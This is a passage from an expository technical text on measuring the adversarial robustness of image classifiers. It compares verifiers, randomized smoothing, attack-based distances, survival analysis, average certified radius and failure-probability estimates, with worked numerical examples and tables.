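Verifiers have improved since 2017, but in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues find that verifiers still don't scale to state-of-the-art networks. To save time, they run a verifier on several radii in parallel. If it proves that a radius of 0.2 is safe, they cancel the run for 0.1, which must also be safe.

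A faster kind of verifier replaces the network with a simplified version that never overestimates the distance to the nearest failure, so its lower bound is valid but may be far too low. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares three such lower bounds with the upper bounds from an attack, but on only ten digits and ten colour photographs, because the tightest of the three takes so long to compute.

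Melis and colleagues say that adversarially trained networks are generally hard to verify, and Bosman and colleagues found that adversarial training usually increases computing time. Reluplex, however, finished 81 of the 90 searches on the adversarially trained digit network and only 38 on the ordinary one. Testers can't assume that searches will fail equally often on the models they compare, which matters when they average the results.

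### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound for much larger networks, but only after changing the model. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, describe the procedure. The smoothed model adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the original model on each noisy copy and outputs the most frequent class. If that class has probability p and the noise has standard deviation σ, the smoothed model's output can't change within a Euclidean distance of

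R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. R is positive only when p is above 0.5.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the tester estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and puts the lower end of a confidence interval into the formula. The number of copies limits the radius the tester can certify, however robust the model is around the input. With 1,000 copies, the best case is that all get the same class. The tester can then be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the best case gives a radius of 1.91. Researchers often average certified radii over a test set, a practice that others have criticized, and the average partly reflects the number of copies sampled.

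The certified radius applies only to the smoothed model. Suppose the original model fails in a thin region of inputs only 0.01 from the seed input, and the noise lands in that region 1% of the time. The original classifies the other 99% of noisy copies correctly, so the smoothed model has a certified radius of 1.16, while the original's distance to failure is 0.01. To benefit from the guarantee, an operator has to deploy the smoothed model and run the original many times for every input.

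### Attack distances against estimated lower bounds

Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tried to bound the distance from above and below for ordinary-sized image classifiers without changing the model. They used 500 CIFAR-10 images and three networks of similar design, one with standard training, one with extra training on randomly altered images, and one with adversarial training.

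For the upper bound, Siedel and colleagues ran two attacks on each picture and kept the smaller distance. Their own attack takes very small steps in the harmful direction and stops as soon as the output changes, because larger steps would overshoot the boundary and inflate the distance. They chose the other attack separately for each norm. For Euclidean distance, they used Carlini and Wagner's, which tended to find the nearest failures but took about 40 times as long on the standard network. Several attacks from a widely used software toolbox, including DeepFool, gave poor results, often with much larger distances. Because they tested the toolbox's version of DeepFool, the fault may lie in the software rather than the method.

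For the lower bound, they used a score called CLEVER. It samples points around the seed input, measures how steeply the classifier's scores change at each, and extrapolates statistically to the steepest slope in the neighbourhood. The steeper the slope, the smaller the input change that could make another class outscore the current one. CLEVER is an estimate, so it isn't guaranteed to be a true lower bound. It can be too high if the sample misses a steep slope, and it is certainly too high if it exceeds the distance to a failure that an attack has found.

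| Network (Euclidean distance) | Mean attack distance | Mean CLEVER score | CLEVER scores above the attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.146 | 0.090 | 15% |
| Random alterations | 0.305 | 0.161 | 17% |
| Adversarial training | 1.778 | 0.402 | 14% |

The percentages are minimum error rates, because a CLEVER score below the attack distance can also be wrong if the attack missed a nearer failure. These results come from the most computationally intensive setting, which took more than 18 hours for the standard network. With a setting that took 15 minutes, 37% of the scores were impossible.

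CLEVER did worst on the network trained on random changes when Siedel and colleagues measured distance by the largest change to any pixel. In that case, 54% of the scores were impossible, and the mean "lower bound" of 0.0128 was above the mean upper bound of 0.0102. They suggest that the training had made the network smooth at most randomly chosen points, so CLEVER's random sampling missed the steep places that an attack finds. Operational testers often train and test with random changes, so they should be especially careful with sampled lower bounds.

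The attack distances were more useful. Measured by the largest change to any pixel, the mean distance was 0.0102 for the network with random alterations, about twice the 0.0052 for the standard one. Under an attack with a common perturbation budget of 8/255, or 0.031, the two networks look almost equally fragile, with accuracies of 1.4% and 0%, because the budget is several times larger than either mean distance and nearly every picture fails on both.

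### Averaging skewed distances

Testing more seed inputs narrows the confidence interval of the mean but does not reduce search error. The five road-sign distances used earlier (1, 2, 3, 10 and 14) have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 5.7. The usual 95% confidence interval is about −1 to 13, which includes impossible negative distances. With 500 seed inputs and the same mean and spread, it would be 5.5 to 6.5. If the attack overestimates every distance by 12%, the whole interval is too high. If each seed input has a lower and an upper bound on its distance, the mean distance for those inputs must lie between the average lower bound and the average upper bound.

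The usual interval is also reliable only if the distances are not too skewed for the sample size. Bosman and colleagues estimated the largest provably safe change for many correctly classified digits on each of 12 networks. For 11 of the networks, the results fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the distances follow a bell curve and the distances have a long tail of large values. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) instead found that approximate radii for 100 inputs per network were compatible with an ordinary bell curve on 25 networks and incompatible on 9. A test with 100 inputs can miss moderate skew, so the two results conflict less than they appear to.

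Skew in the distances affects which model ranks higher on mean distance. Suppose the distances to failure for two models are log-normal, with a median of 1 for model A and 1.3 for model B. A's distances are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1 in their natural logarithms, against 0.5 for B's. A has the higher mean, 1.65 against 1.47, because a minority of its inputs are very robust. But A fails within a distance of 0.5 on 24% of inputs, and B on only 3%. A tester who reports the median and a low percentile alongside the mean would notice this.

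Comparisons are more precise when both models are tested on the same seed inputs. Bosman and colleagues found that a digit that can be changed a lot before one network misclassifies it can usually be changed a lot on other networks too, although the correlation was weaker on test data than on training data. Subtracting one model's distance to failure from the other's on each input removes much of this shared variation. But some inputs that one network misclassified after a small change needed a considerably larger change before another network failed.

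Some testers want a claim about all inputs the model may receive, which a mean distance to failure can't support. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (2025) uses learning theory to calculate how many sampled inputs a tester must check to support a guarantee about the whole model. The tester can check each input with an attack or a proof, but an attack gives a less reliable result if it misses failures.

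### Searches that end without a failure

A search can also run out of time without finding a failure, and leaving out such inputs again tends to lower the mean. In the searches by Carlini and colleagues on the ordinary digit network, for example, the attack distances averaged 0.042 in the 38 searches that Reluplex finished. Their figures for all 90 searches imply an average of about 0.078 in the other 52.

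Researchers have dealt with the gaps in different ways. Carlini and colleagues recorded the last upper bound found before time ran out. Siedel and colleagues found no failure for 4% of pictures on the adversarially trained network, and assigned each of these the largest distance found for any other picture. Bosman and colleagues suggest that a fitted distribution can support assumptions about the missing values. However, most of their distributions for adversarially trained networks did not fit the log-normal curve, and they found that verifying these networks took the most computation.

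Survival analysis is a more systematic method. Medical statisticians developed it for studies in which some patients are still alive at the end. Those patients' survival times are censored, meaning they are known only to exceed some value. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025) applies survival analysis to models under attack and measures survival in time, but the same calculation works with distance.

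Suppose a tester searches outwards from five seed inputs. Three searches find failures, at distances of 2, 4 and 7. The other two run out of time, one after proving there is no failure within 3 and the other after proving there is none within 10. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of inputs that have no failure within each distance. At every failure, it multiplies the previous share by the proportion of inputs still under observation that did not fail.

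| Distance | Inputs still under observation | Event | Estimated share without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | Failure | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 3 | 4 | Search stops | 0.80 |
| 4 | 3 | Failure | 0.80 × 2/3 = 0.53 |
| 7 | 2 | Failure | 0.53 × 1/2 = 0.27 |
| 10 | 1 | Search stops | 0.27 |

The input whose search stopped at 3 counts as not having failed at distance 2 and is excluded beyond distance 3. Adding up the share of inputs that have not failed over distances from 0 to 10 gives 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.80 + 3 × 0.53 + 3 × 0.27 = 6.0. This is a restricted mean, in which any distance above 10 counts as 10.

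Suppose the two unfinished inputs would have failed at 9 and 14. The true mean is then 7.2, or 6.4 if distances above 10 count as 10. The survival estimate of 6.0 is closer than the mean from dropping the two inputs (4.3) or from treating their stopping points as failures (5.2). The survival estimate also gives the true median of 7, where the estimated share first falls below one half, while both simpler methods give a median of 4.

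Survival analysis has two requirements that robustness searches can easily violate. First, an input may count as surviving up to a given distance only if it has no nearer failure. Only a verifier can prove this, since an attack that finds nothing may have missed a failure. Second, the search must stop for reasons unrelated to how far away the failure is. If the verifier runs out of time mostly on the most robust inputs, as the digit searches suggest, the survival estimate will still be too low, though it discards less information than dropping those inputs would. When the tester has both a lower and an upper bound on the distance to failure for an unfinished input, a version of survival analysis for intervals can use both.

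### Variation between training seeds

Even an exact mean over many inputs describes only one trained network. A number called the training seed, which is unrelated to seed inputs, determines the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on handwritten digits, changing only the training seed. They stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% accuracy, then gave a verifier five minutes on each of the same 100 inputs to prove that the output would not change within a fixed ε.

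At ε = 0.007, the verifier succeeded on an average of 54.3% of inputs, but the standard deviation between networks was 28.9 percentage points, compared with only 0.057 points for accuracy. For networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars, certified robustness had a standard deviation of up to 11.8 points, against 0.198 for accuracy. Le and Cao also looked at 11 papers that claim improvements in certified robustness. The largest gain in each paper ranged from about 2 to 10 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval.

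Choosing the best of several training seeds is not a reliable fix, because a network that does well on some inputs may not do well on others. Le and Cao split the 100 inputs into halves and compared the networks' performance on each. The correlation between halves was at least 0.97 for the digits but as low as 0.31 for the Mars pictures.

Le and Cao call their work preliminary, and they used ten networks of a single design for each task. They also measured the share of inputs whose distance to failure is above a cut-off, which can exaggerate differences in distance. The average share for digits fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at ε = 0.008, so two networks whose distances differ by 0.001, a seventh of the budget, could differ by about 30 points in certified share. Part of the spread between networks may also come from the time limit, since an input that the verifier can't settle in five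 minutes counts as uncertified.

On this rough estimate, mean distances would vary by about 10% to 15% between training seeds, which is much less than the certified shares vary but enough to hide a small improvement. To compare two training methods, and not just two finished networks, a tester has to train several networks with each method and include the variation between them in the confidence interval.

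## Mean distance compared with accuracy under attack

Mean distance and robust accuracy are computed from the same distances to failure, but they can rank two models in opposite orders.

### The area under the curve of robust accuracy

Suppose the tester fixes one set of allowed changes and one way of measuring their size, and gives a distance of zero to any input that the model already gets wrong. The model then handles an input correctly under every change up to ε exactly when the input's distance to failure is greater than ε. Robust accuracy at ε is therefore the share of inputs whose distance exceeds ε. Plotted against ε, this share starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and falls in steps as the budget grows. The area under the curve equals the mean distance to failure, for the following reasons:

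1. For a single input with distance Δ, the curve is at 1 for budgets from 0 to Δ and at 0 beyond. The area under it is a rectangle of height 1 and width Δ, so it equals Δ.
2. Robust accuracy over n inputs is the average of n such curves.
3. The area under an average of curves is the average of their areas, (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n.

Mathematicians call this rule the layer-cake representation, and *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (2026) contains the same proof for an unrelated score. The five road-sign distances of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 14 illustrate the rule. Robust accuracy is 100% up to a budget of 1, 80% up to 2, 60% up to 3, 40% up to 10 and 20% up to 14. The area under the accuracy curve is 1 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6, which is also the mean distance.

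If the tester leaves out seed inputs that the model already gets wrong, the mean is the area under the accuracy curve divided by ordinary accuracy. In the earlier example, ordinary accuracy was 60%, so leaving out the wrong inputs raised the mean from 3 to 3 / 0.6 = 5. Paul and colleagues count changed outputs as failures, so their mean is the area under a different curve, which shows the share of inputs whose output stays the same at each distance.

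The rule also requires true distances. Attacks give upper bounds on these distances, so a curve drawn from their results is never below the true curve, and the area under it is never smaller than the true area.

The rule also doesn't connect a mean distance in one norm with robust accuracy in another. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) attacked 30 image classifiers trained to resist attacks. Of the 20 models for CIFAR-10, the one with the largest area in the L∞ norm ranked 13th in L0, 14th in L1 and 16th in L2.

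### Models whose curves cross

Suppose two models are tested on the same ten inputs. Model A fails at a distance of 1.0 on all ten, while model B fails at 0.1 on four and at 3.0 on six. B has the higher mean distance, (4 × 0.1 + 6 × 3.0) / 10 = 1.84 compared with 1.0, and the higher median, 3.0 compared with 1.0. But if attacks are limited to a distance of 0.5, A has a robust accuracy of 100% and B has 60%.

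The curves explain the disagreement. Between budgets of 0.1 and 1.0, A is ahead by 40 percentage points, a difference of 0.36 in area. Between 1.0 and 3.0, B is ahead by 60 points, a difference of 1.2. B's mean is therefore higher only because of its lead at budgets above 1.0. If changes that large never happen, or if they make a picture unrecognisable, B's higher mean has no practical value.

In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found crossings like this among real networks. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three of these networks, where ε is the largest change to any pixel.

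| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| A loss function designed for robustness | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins in two norms at once | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training gives the best result at the smallest budget and the worst at the largest. If straight lines join the points, the network with the robust loss function has about 31% more area under its curve between 1/255 and 8/255 than the adversarially trained one. It would therefore probably have the larger mean distance, although it does worse at 1/255.

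A tester who reports robust accuracy at one budget can make either of two such models look better by choosing the budget. Risse and colleagues prove that, for any two non-overlapping sets of budgets, there are data on which one classifier does better at every budget in the first set and another does better at every budget in the second. Of the 22 papers on adversarial robustness they reviewed from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one budget. When Scionis and colleagues ranked their 20 CIFAR-10 models at ten budgets in Euclidean distance, 17 moved by at least five places.

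Scionis and colleagues propose a ranking that avoids an arbitrary budget. They imagine a model whose distance to failure on each picture is the largest that any tested model achieved. They then divide each real model's area by the area of this imaginary one. The divisor is the same for every model, so the order is the same as the order by mean distance. If A and B are the only models, the imaginary model has a mean of 2.2, so A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.84. These scores don't show A's advantage at 0.5. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that an area doesn't show whether a model is stronger against small changes or large ones, and they advise users to consider which part of the curve matters to them.

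### The case against average certified radius

Researchers who use randomized smoothing often report the average certified radius. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) gives the usual definition, which counts the radius of a misclassified input as zero. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines certified accuracy at a given radius as the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. By the same argument as before, the average certified radius is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

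Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using average certified radius. They found ten conference papers from 2020 to 2024 that used customized models and claimed the best results so far. Seven based this claim on a higher average radius, although their certified accuracy was not higher at every radius.

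Their theorem concerns a classifier that always outputs the most common class. With K classes, at least 1/K of the inputs belong to that class, and the classifier gets every noisy copy of them right. When all N copies of an input get the same class, the certified radius is σ × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)), where α is the accepted chance of error. This radius grows without limit as N increases, so the tester can raise the average radius above any value by sampling enough copies.

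However, the average grows very slowly with the number of copies. With ten equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001, the usual 100,000 copies give the constant classifier an average of 0.38. An average above 1 would take about 10²⁴ copies of each input, so the theorem is a weak objection to the averages that researchers publish.

The constant classifier is a stronger objection to a mean of exact distances, which doesn't depend on sampling. If none of the allowed changes alters the correct answer, this classifier never fails on inputs of the class it always predicts. Their distance to failure is infinite, so the mean is infinite too, even though all other inputs count as zero. With ten equally common classes, its robust accuracy is 10% at every attack budget.

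Sun and colleagues also show that the number of noisy copies can change the ranking. They compare the constant classifier, on two equally common classes, with one that correctly classifies 90% of the noisy copies of every input. The constant classifier scores higher with 50 copies (0.565 against 0.544), lower with 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and higher again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909). This problem comes from estimating a probability from a sample, so it does not affect exact distances.

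Another objection is that easy inputs dominate the average. With σ = 1 and 100,000 copies, raising the share of noisy copies that the model gets right from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much to an input's radius as raising it from 0% to 76%. Inputs with a share below 50% add nothing. The imbalance is this extreme only in randomized smoothing, because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 100%. Any mean distance has a milder form of this imbalance, since moving a robust input's nearest failure from 10 to 11 raises the mean as much as moving a fragile input's from 0 to 1.

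To test whether concentrating on easy inputs could raise the average, Sun and colleagues modified a standard method that trains a network on noisy pictures. After a warm-up period, they discarded the pictures that the network still got wrong under most of the noise. They then trained more often on pictures with large radii and searched for noise that would fool the network on the easy ones. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, where they discarded 20% of the training pictures.

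| Training method | Average certified radius | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard noise training | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| Best earlier method | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |
| Sun and colleagues' modified training | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

The modified training raised the average by 35%, slightly more than the best earlier method did, but the share of pictures certified at radius 0 fell by 9.4 points. The five earlier methods also did worse than standard noise training at radius 0. Discarding pictures seems to have caused little of the loss at this noise level. Used alone, it left 68.4% of pictures certified at radius 0, compared with 63.4% for the search for harmful noise alone.

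Developers could raise any mean distance with the same trade, by neglecting some inputs and moving the failures of others farther away. The trade can be worthwhile, since the modified training certifies nearly five times as many pictures as standard training at a radius of 1.75, and Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress at large radii. But someone who needs protection only up to a radius of 0.25 would be better off with standard training, which certifies 57.6% of pictures at that radius, compared with 54.8% for the modified training.

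Sun and colleagues recommend replacing the average with the distribution, over the test set, of each input's share of correctly classified noisy copies. A tester can use this distribution to calculate certified accuracy for any number of copies. They call one model better than another only if, for every threshold from 50% to 100%, more of its inputs have a share above that threshold, so some pairs of models can't be ranked. If the number of copies and the confidence level are fixed, they recommend reporting the highest certified accuracy at each radius across different values of σ.

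Researchers still use the average, sometimes with additional information. *RRISE* (2026), for instance, includes the distribution of certified radii and recommends reading the average alongside the share of inputs close to the certification threshold.

### Alternatives to the plain mean

The simplest remedy is to publish the whole curve. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting an attack's success rate against the budget, up to a budget at which the attack succeeds on every input. Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also prefer curves to accuracy at a few chosen budgets. If one model's accuracy under attack is higher at every budget, its mean distance is also higher. If the accuracy curves cross, the tester has to decide which budgets matter and can then choose a single number to match.

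A low quantile describes the fragile inputs. The 10th percentile of the distances is roughly the budget at which robust accuracy falls to 90%, so a tester can read it off the robust accuracy curve. The median did not help with models A and B because B is fragile on only 40% of inputs, and any percentile above the 40th misses those inputs.

A capped mean limits the influence of very robust inputs. Like the restricted mean in survival analysis, it counts every distance above a cap c as c, which gives the area under the curve up to c. A has the higher capped mean for any cap between 0.1 and 1.6, and B has the higher one for any cap above that. The tester still has to choose the cap, but the result does not depend on accuracy at one exact budget. The cap also keeps the mean finite when a model never fails on some inputs. For example, with ten equally common classes, the constant classifier has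 a capped mean of 0.1 × c.

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, split the information into two numbers. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose distance to failure is at most ε. Adversarial severity is the mean distance among those inputs only. They ignore larger distances because they are concerned with changes too small to affect how a person would label the picture. In their experiments they set ε to 20 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The two numbers determine the mean capped at ε:

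capped mean = frequency × severity + (1 − frequency) × ε.

With ε = 0.5, the capped mean for model B is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.34. Model A has no failures within 0.5, so its capped mean is 0.5.

Severity can be misleading on its own. A smaller number means failures are closer and therefore worse. Suppose a model has two failures within ε = 0.5, at distances of 0.1 and 0.4, and retraining moves the second out to 0.6. The frequency halves, which is an improvement, but the severity drops from 0.25 to 0.1, as if the model had become worse. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency usually more important than severity, which they use to distinguish networks with similar frequencies.

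They also warn against measuring either number with the same search that produced the training examples. They retrained a network on failures that Szegedy and colleagues' search found. The retrained network looked more robust than the original when they repeated that search, but not when they used their own, more accurate one.

Expected viable performance, which McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023) propose in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, averages accuracy over budgets but counts it as zero wherever it is below a minimum useful level, τ. They give the example of a system that reads handwriting on mail. If error rates above 5% cost a business more than the system saves, the business won't use it at 90% accuracy any more than at 60%. In symbols, the score is

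∫ a(δ) × [1 if a(δ) ≥ τ, otherwise 0] × p(δ) dδ,

where a(δ) is accuracy under changes of size δ and p(δ) is how likely changes of that size are. If p is unknown, McCoppin and colleagues weight all sizes equally. Apart from a constant factor, the score is then the area under the curve up to the point where accuracy first drops below τ. With τ = 0, it is the mean distance to failure. Reporting the mean distance therefore amounts to treating all budgets as equally likely and any accuracy above zero as useful. Even with a realistic p(δ), the score is not a failure probability if an attacker picks the worst change of each size.

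Which model ranks first depends on τ. McCoppin and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with three adversarially trained ones. The ordinary network scored highest when τ was above about 95%. A network trained against small changes scored highest between 85% and 95%, and one trained against larger changes scored highest at lower thresholds. They say that τ should be chosen from the costs and benefits of the application, but they also suggest default values, such as 25% for ten classes. That default only requires a model to do clearly better than guessing, so it would be far too low for a road-sign classifier.

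The table applies these alternatives to models A and B.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 1.0 | 1.84 | B |
| 10th percentile of distance | 1.0 | 0.1 | A |
| Mean capped at 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.64 | A |
| Mean capped at 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.24 | B |
| Adversarial frequency, ε = 0.5 | 0% | 40% | A |
| Expected viable performance, τ = 70% | 1.0 | 0.1 | A |
| Expected viable performance, τ = 50% | 1.0 | 1.84 | B |

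### Ordinary changes and the attacker's changes

All these comparisons use a single set of allowed changes, but an operational mean distance and an adversarial one usually involve two sets, the scenario domain and the set of variants the attacker can produce. Suppose both distances use the same distance measure and failure test. If the attacker can produce every variant in the scenario domain, the operational distance is at least as large as the adversarial one, because the attacker can also produce the nearest ordinary failure.

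The inequality holds for each seed input, so it also holds for the means. It holds for the curves too, so at every budget the share of inputs on which the model withstands all ordinary changes is at least its robust accuracy.

The inequality holds for true distances but not necessarily for measured ones. Suppose the nearest adversarial failure is at distance 2 and the nearest ordinary failure is at distance 3, but an attack only finds a failure at distance 5. The measured adversarial distance is then larger than the operational distance.

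If neither set contains the other, either distance can be larger. For example, a dark picture of a road sign might have 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. Fog might lighten every pixel by the same amount, while an attacker might be able to put stickers over at most 50 pixels, changing each by up to 1. Fog that lightens every pixel by 0.03 has a Euclidean length of √10,000 × 0.03 = 3, and stickers that change 36 pixels by 1 have a length of √36 = 6. Two classifiers might fail as follows.

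| Classifier | Nearest failure in fog | Nearest failure with stickers |
|---|---|---|
| First | All pixels lighter by 0.03, distance 3 | 36 pixels changed by 1, distance 6 |
| Second | All pixels lighter by 0.05, distance 5 | 4 pixels changed by 1, distance 2 |

The operational distance is half the adversarial distance for the first classifier and two and a half times as large for the second. A tester could not use either measurement to put a limit on the other.

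Rotation causes the same difficulty with the more usual attacker, who can change every pixel by at most 8/255. When a camera tilts by ten degrees, pixels along the edge of a Stop sign switch between red and the colour of the background, a far larger change than 8/255. A classifier could have 90% robust accuracy against this attacker and still fail on every tilted sign. For this reason, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* lists rotations, shifts and common image corruptions as additional tests for any defence that its developers present as general.

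## Distance to failure and how often failures happen

A distance to failure measures how far away a single bad input is. To turn it into a failure probability, a tester also needs to know how inputs vary in use and how much of the surrounding input space fails. In one simple case, a short formula accounts for both.

### Gaussian noise and a flat boundary

Suppose ordinary use adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, and the model fails on everything beyond a flat boundary at Euclidean distance d from the seed input. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. This part also has standard deviation σ, however many input values there are, so the failure probability is

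Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z. The model fails on 15.9% of noisy copies if d = σ, on 2.3% if d = 2σ, and on 0.135%, or about 1 in 740, if d = 3σ.

Structural engineers use the same relation and call d/σ the reliability index. Hasofer and Lind gave the index its usual geometric definition in 1974. The engineer expresses each uncertain quantity in standard deviations from its mean, then measures the distance from the average state to the nearest state in which the structure fails. Suppose a beam's strength averages 50 units with a standard deviation of 4, and its load averages 30 with a standard deviation of 3. The margin between them averages 20 and has a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5. The index is therefore 20/5 = 4, and the beam fails with probability Φ(−4), about 1 in 32,000.

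Measuring distance in standard deviations also determines how many degrees of rotation are equivalent to a one-pixel shift. In the earlier example, model A first failed at a rotation of 10 degrees or a shift of 6 pixels, and model B at 20 degrees or 3 pixels. If cameras in use vary with a standard deviation of 5 degrees in angle and 1 pixel in position, A's nearest failure is 2 standard deviations away and B's is 3, so B is more robust. The tester needs data on real cameras to estimate these standard deviations.

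Even when every boundary is flat, the mean distance doesn't determine the failure probability, because Φ(−d/σ) falls steeply as d grows. With σ = 1, the five road-sign distances of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 14 give an average failure probability of 3.7%, most of it from the sign at distance 1. Five signs all at distance 6 have the same mean but fail in only about one in a billion noisy copies. This is the lowest failure probability possible for a mean of 6, so putting the mean into the formula gives the most optimistic estimate.

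The amount of noise can also change which model fails more often. In the comparison with robust accuracy, model A fails at a distance of 1.0 on all ten inputs, while model B fails at 0.1 on four and at 3.0 on six. With σ = 0.5, A fails on 2.3% of noisy copies and B on 16.8%, but with σ = 2, A fails on 30.9% and B on 23.2%. B has the higher mean distance regardless of the noise, but it fails less often only when the noise is strong.

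### Thin, curved and enclosing failure regions

The formula breaks down when the failure region has another shape. In every row of the table below, the nearest failure is at 3σ.

| Where the model fails | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Everywhere beyond a flat boundary | 0.135% |
| Only in a flat layer 0.01σ thick | 0.0044% |
| On every change longer than 3σ, with 2 input values | 1.1% |
| On every change longer than 3σ, with 100 input values | Almost 100% |

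The last row holds because Gaussian noise on n input values has a typical length of σ√n. For 100 values this is 10σ, so almost every noisy copy is much farther than 3σ from the original input. With many input values, a distance to failure of 3σ is therefore compatible with almost any failure probability.

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a drawing of two classifiers around the same input. The first classifier's nearest failure is farther away than the second's, but the first gets most of the inputs within a fixed radius wrong, while the second gets most of them right. The second is the better choice for randomized smoothing, because smoothing depends on the network's most frequent output.

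In 2022, Scher and Trügler argued more generally that adversarial distance is not necessarily a valid measure of robustness to naturally occurring changes. They proposed modelling the input changes that can occur in each application and sampling from them to estimate how often they alter a prediction. Their method suits models with few input values.

### Random noise in many dimensions

In 2016, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved that if the decision boundary is nearly flat, random noise must be roughly √n times as long as the smallest harmful change to cause failures. An attacker can put the whole change into the harmful direction, but noise spreads over all n input dimensions and has only about 1/√n of its length in that direction.

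CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so the factor is about 55. Siedel and colleagues found failures at an average Euclidean distance of 0.146 for their ordinarily trained network. Noise must have a total length of about 8.1 for its typical component in the harmful direction to reach 0.146. Even with noise of that length, only 16% of noisy copies would fail if the boundary were flat and 0.146 away.

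Strong noise can cause more failures than the flat formula predicts. In the digit experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, the random noise was about sixteen times as large per pixel as the adversarial changes. Each image has 784 pixels, so the adversarial changes had a length of about √784/16 = 1.75 standard deviations of the noise. A flat boundary at that distance would give a failure probability of 4%, but the network got 49% of the noisy digits wrong. The gap may arise because a digit has nine wrong labels, each with its own boundary, and because the boundaries may curve towards the digit.

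The factor of √n applies only to noise without a pattern. Fog lightens neighbouring pixels together, and if a classifier's harmful direction happens to resemble fog, fog can cause a failure at the same distance as a targeted change. A classifier that withstands strong pixel noise may therefore still fail in light fog.

### From a failure probability to a distance

A tester who knows the failure probability can bound the distance from noisy inputs to failure. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues used this argument in 2019 to connect errors on noisy inputs with adversarial examples. It relies on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which concerns how fast a region grows as its edge moves outwards.

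Suppose the model fails on a share μ of noisy copies, where μ is at most one half. Enlarge the failure region by adding every input within a distance s of it. The inequality guarantees that the enlarged region contains at least a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + s/σ)

of the noisy copies. A flat boundary gives exactly this share, and every other shape gives at least as much. The share reaches one half when s = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). If μ is 1%, s is about 2.33σ, so at least half of the noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of a failure. The noise on a CIFAR-10 picture has a length of about 55σ, so a typical noisy copy is at least 24 times closer to a failure than to the original picture.

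Conversely, if at least half of the noisy copies are more than 3σ from every failure, the failure probability can't exceed 0.135%. A tester could therefore get an upper limit on the failure probability under that noise by measuring distances from noisy copies instead of from the clean seed input. This requires lower bounds on the distances, but attacks give upper bounds. The tester would also have to allow for having sampled only some of the noisy copies.

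### Estimating the probability directly

Other researchers estimate how often a model fails without measuring its distance to failure. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a measure called probabilistic robustness for settings without an attacker. They argue that the usual definition of robustness around one input is too strict, because a single very unlikely variant of that input can violate it, and too weak, because it guarantees nothing about other inputs.

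Their definition uses pairs of inputs, x and x′, drawn from the distribution of real inputs. Among pairs no more than δ apart, the outputs must satisfy

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k × ‖x′ − x‖

with probability at least 1 − q. Here f(x) is a list of numbers, such as the probability the model gives to each label, and the tester chooses δ, k and q. A model meets the definition if its outputs rarely change more than k times as much as its inputs.

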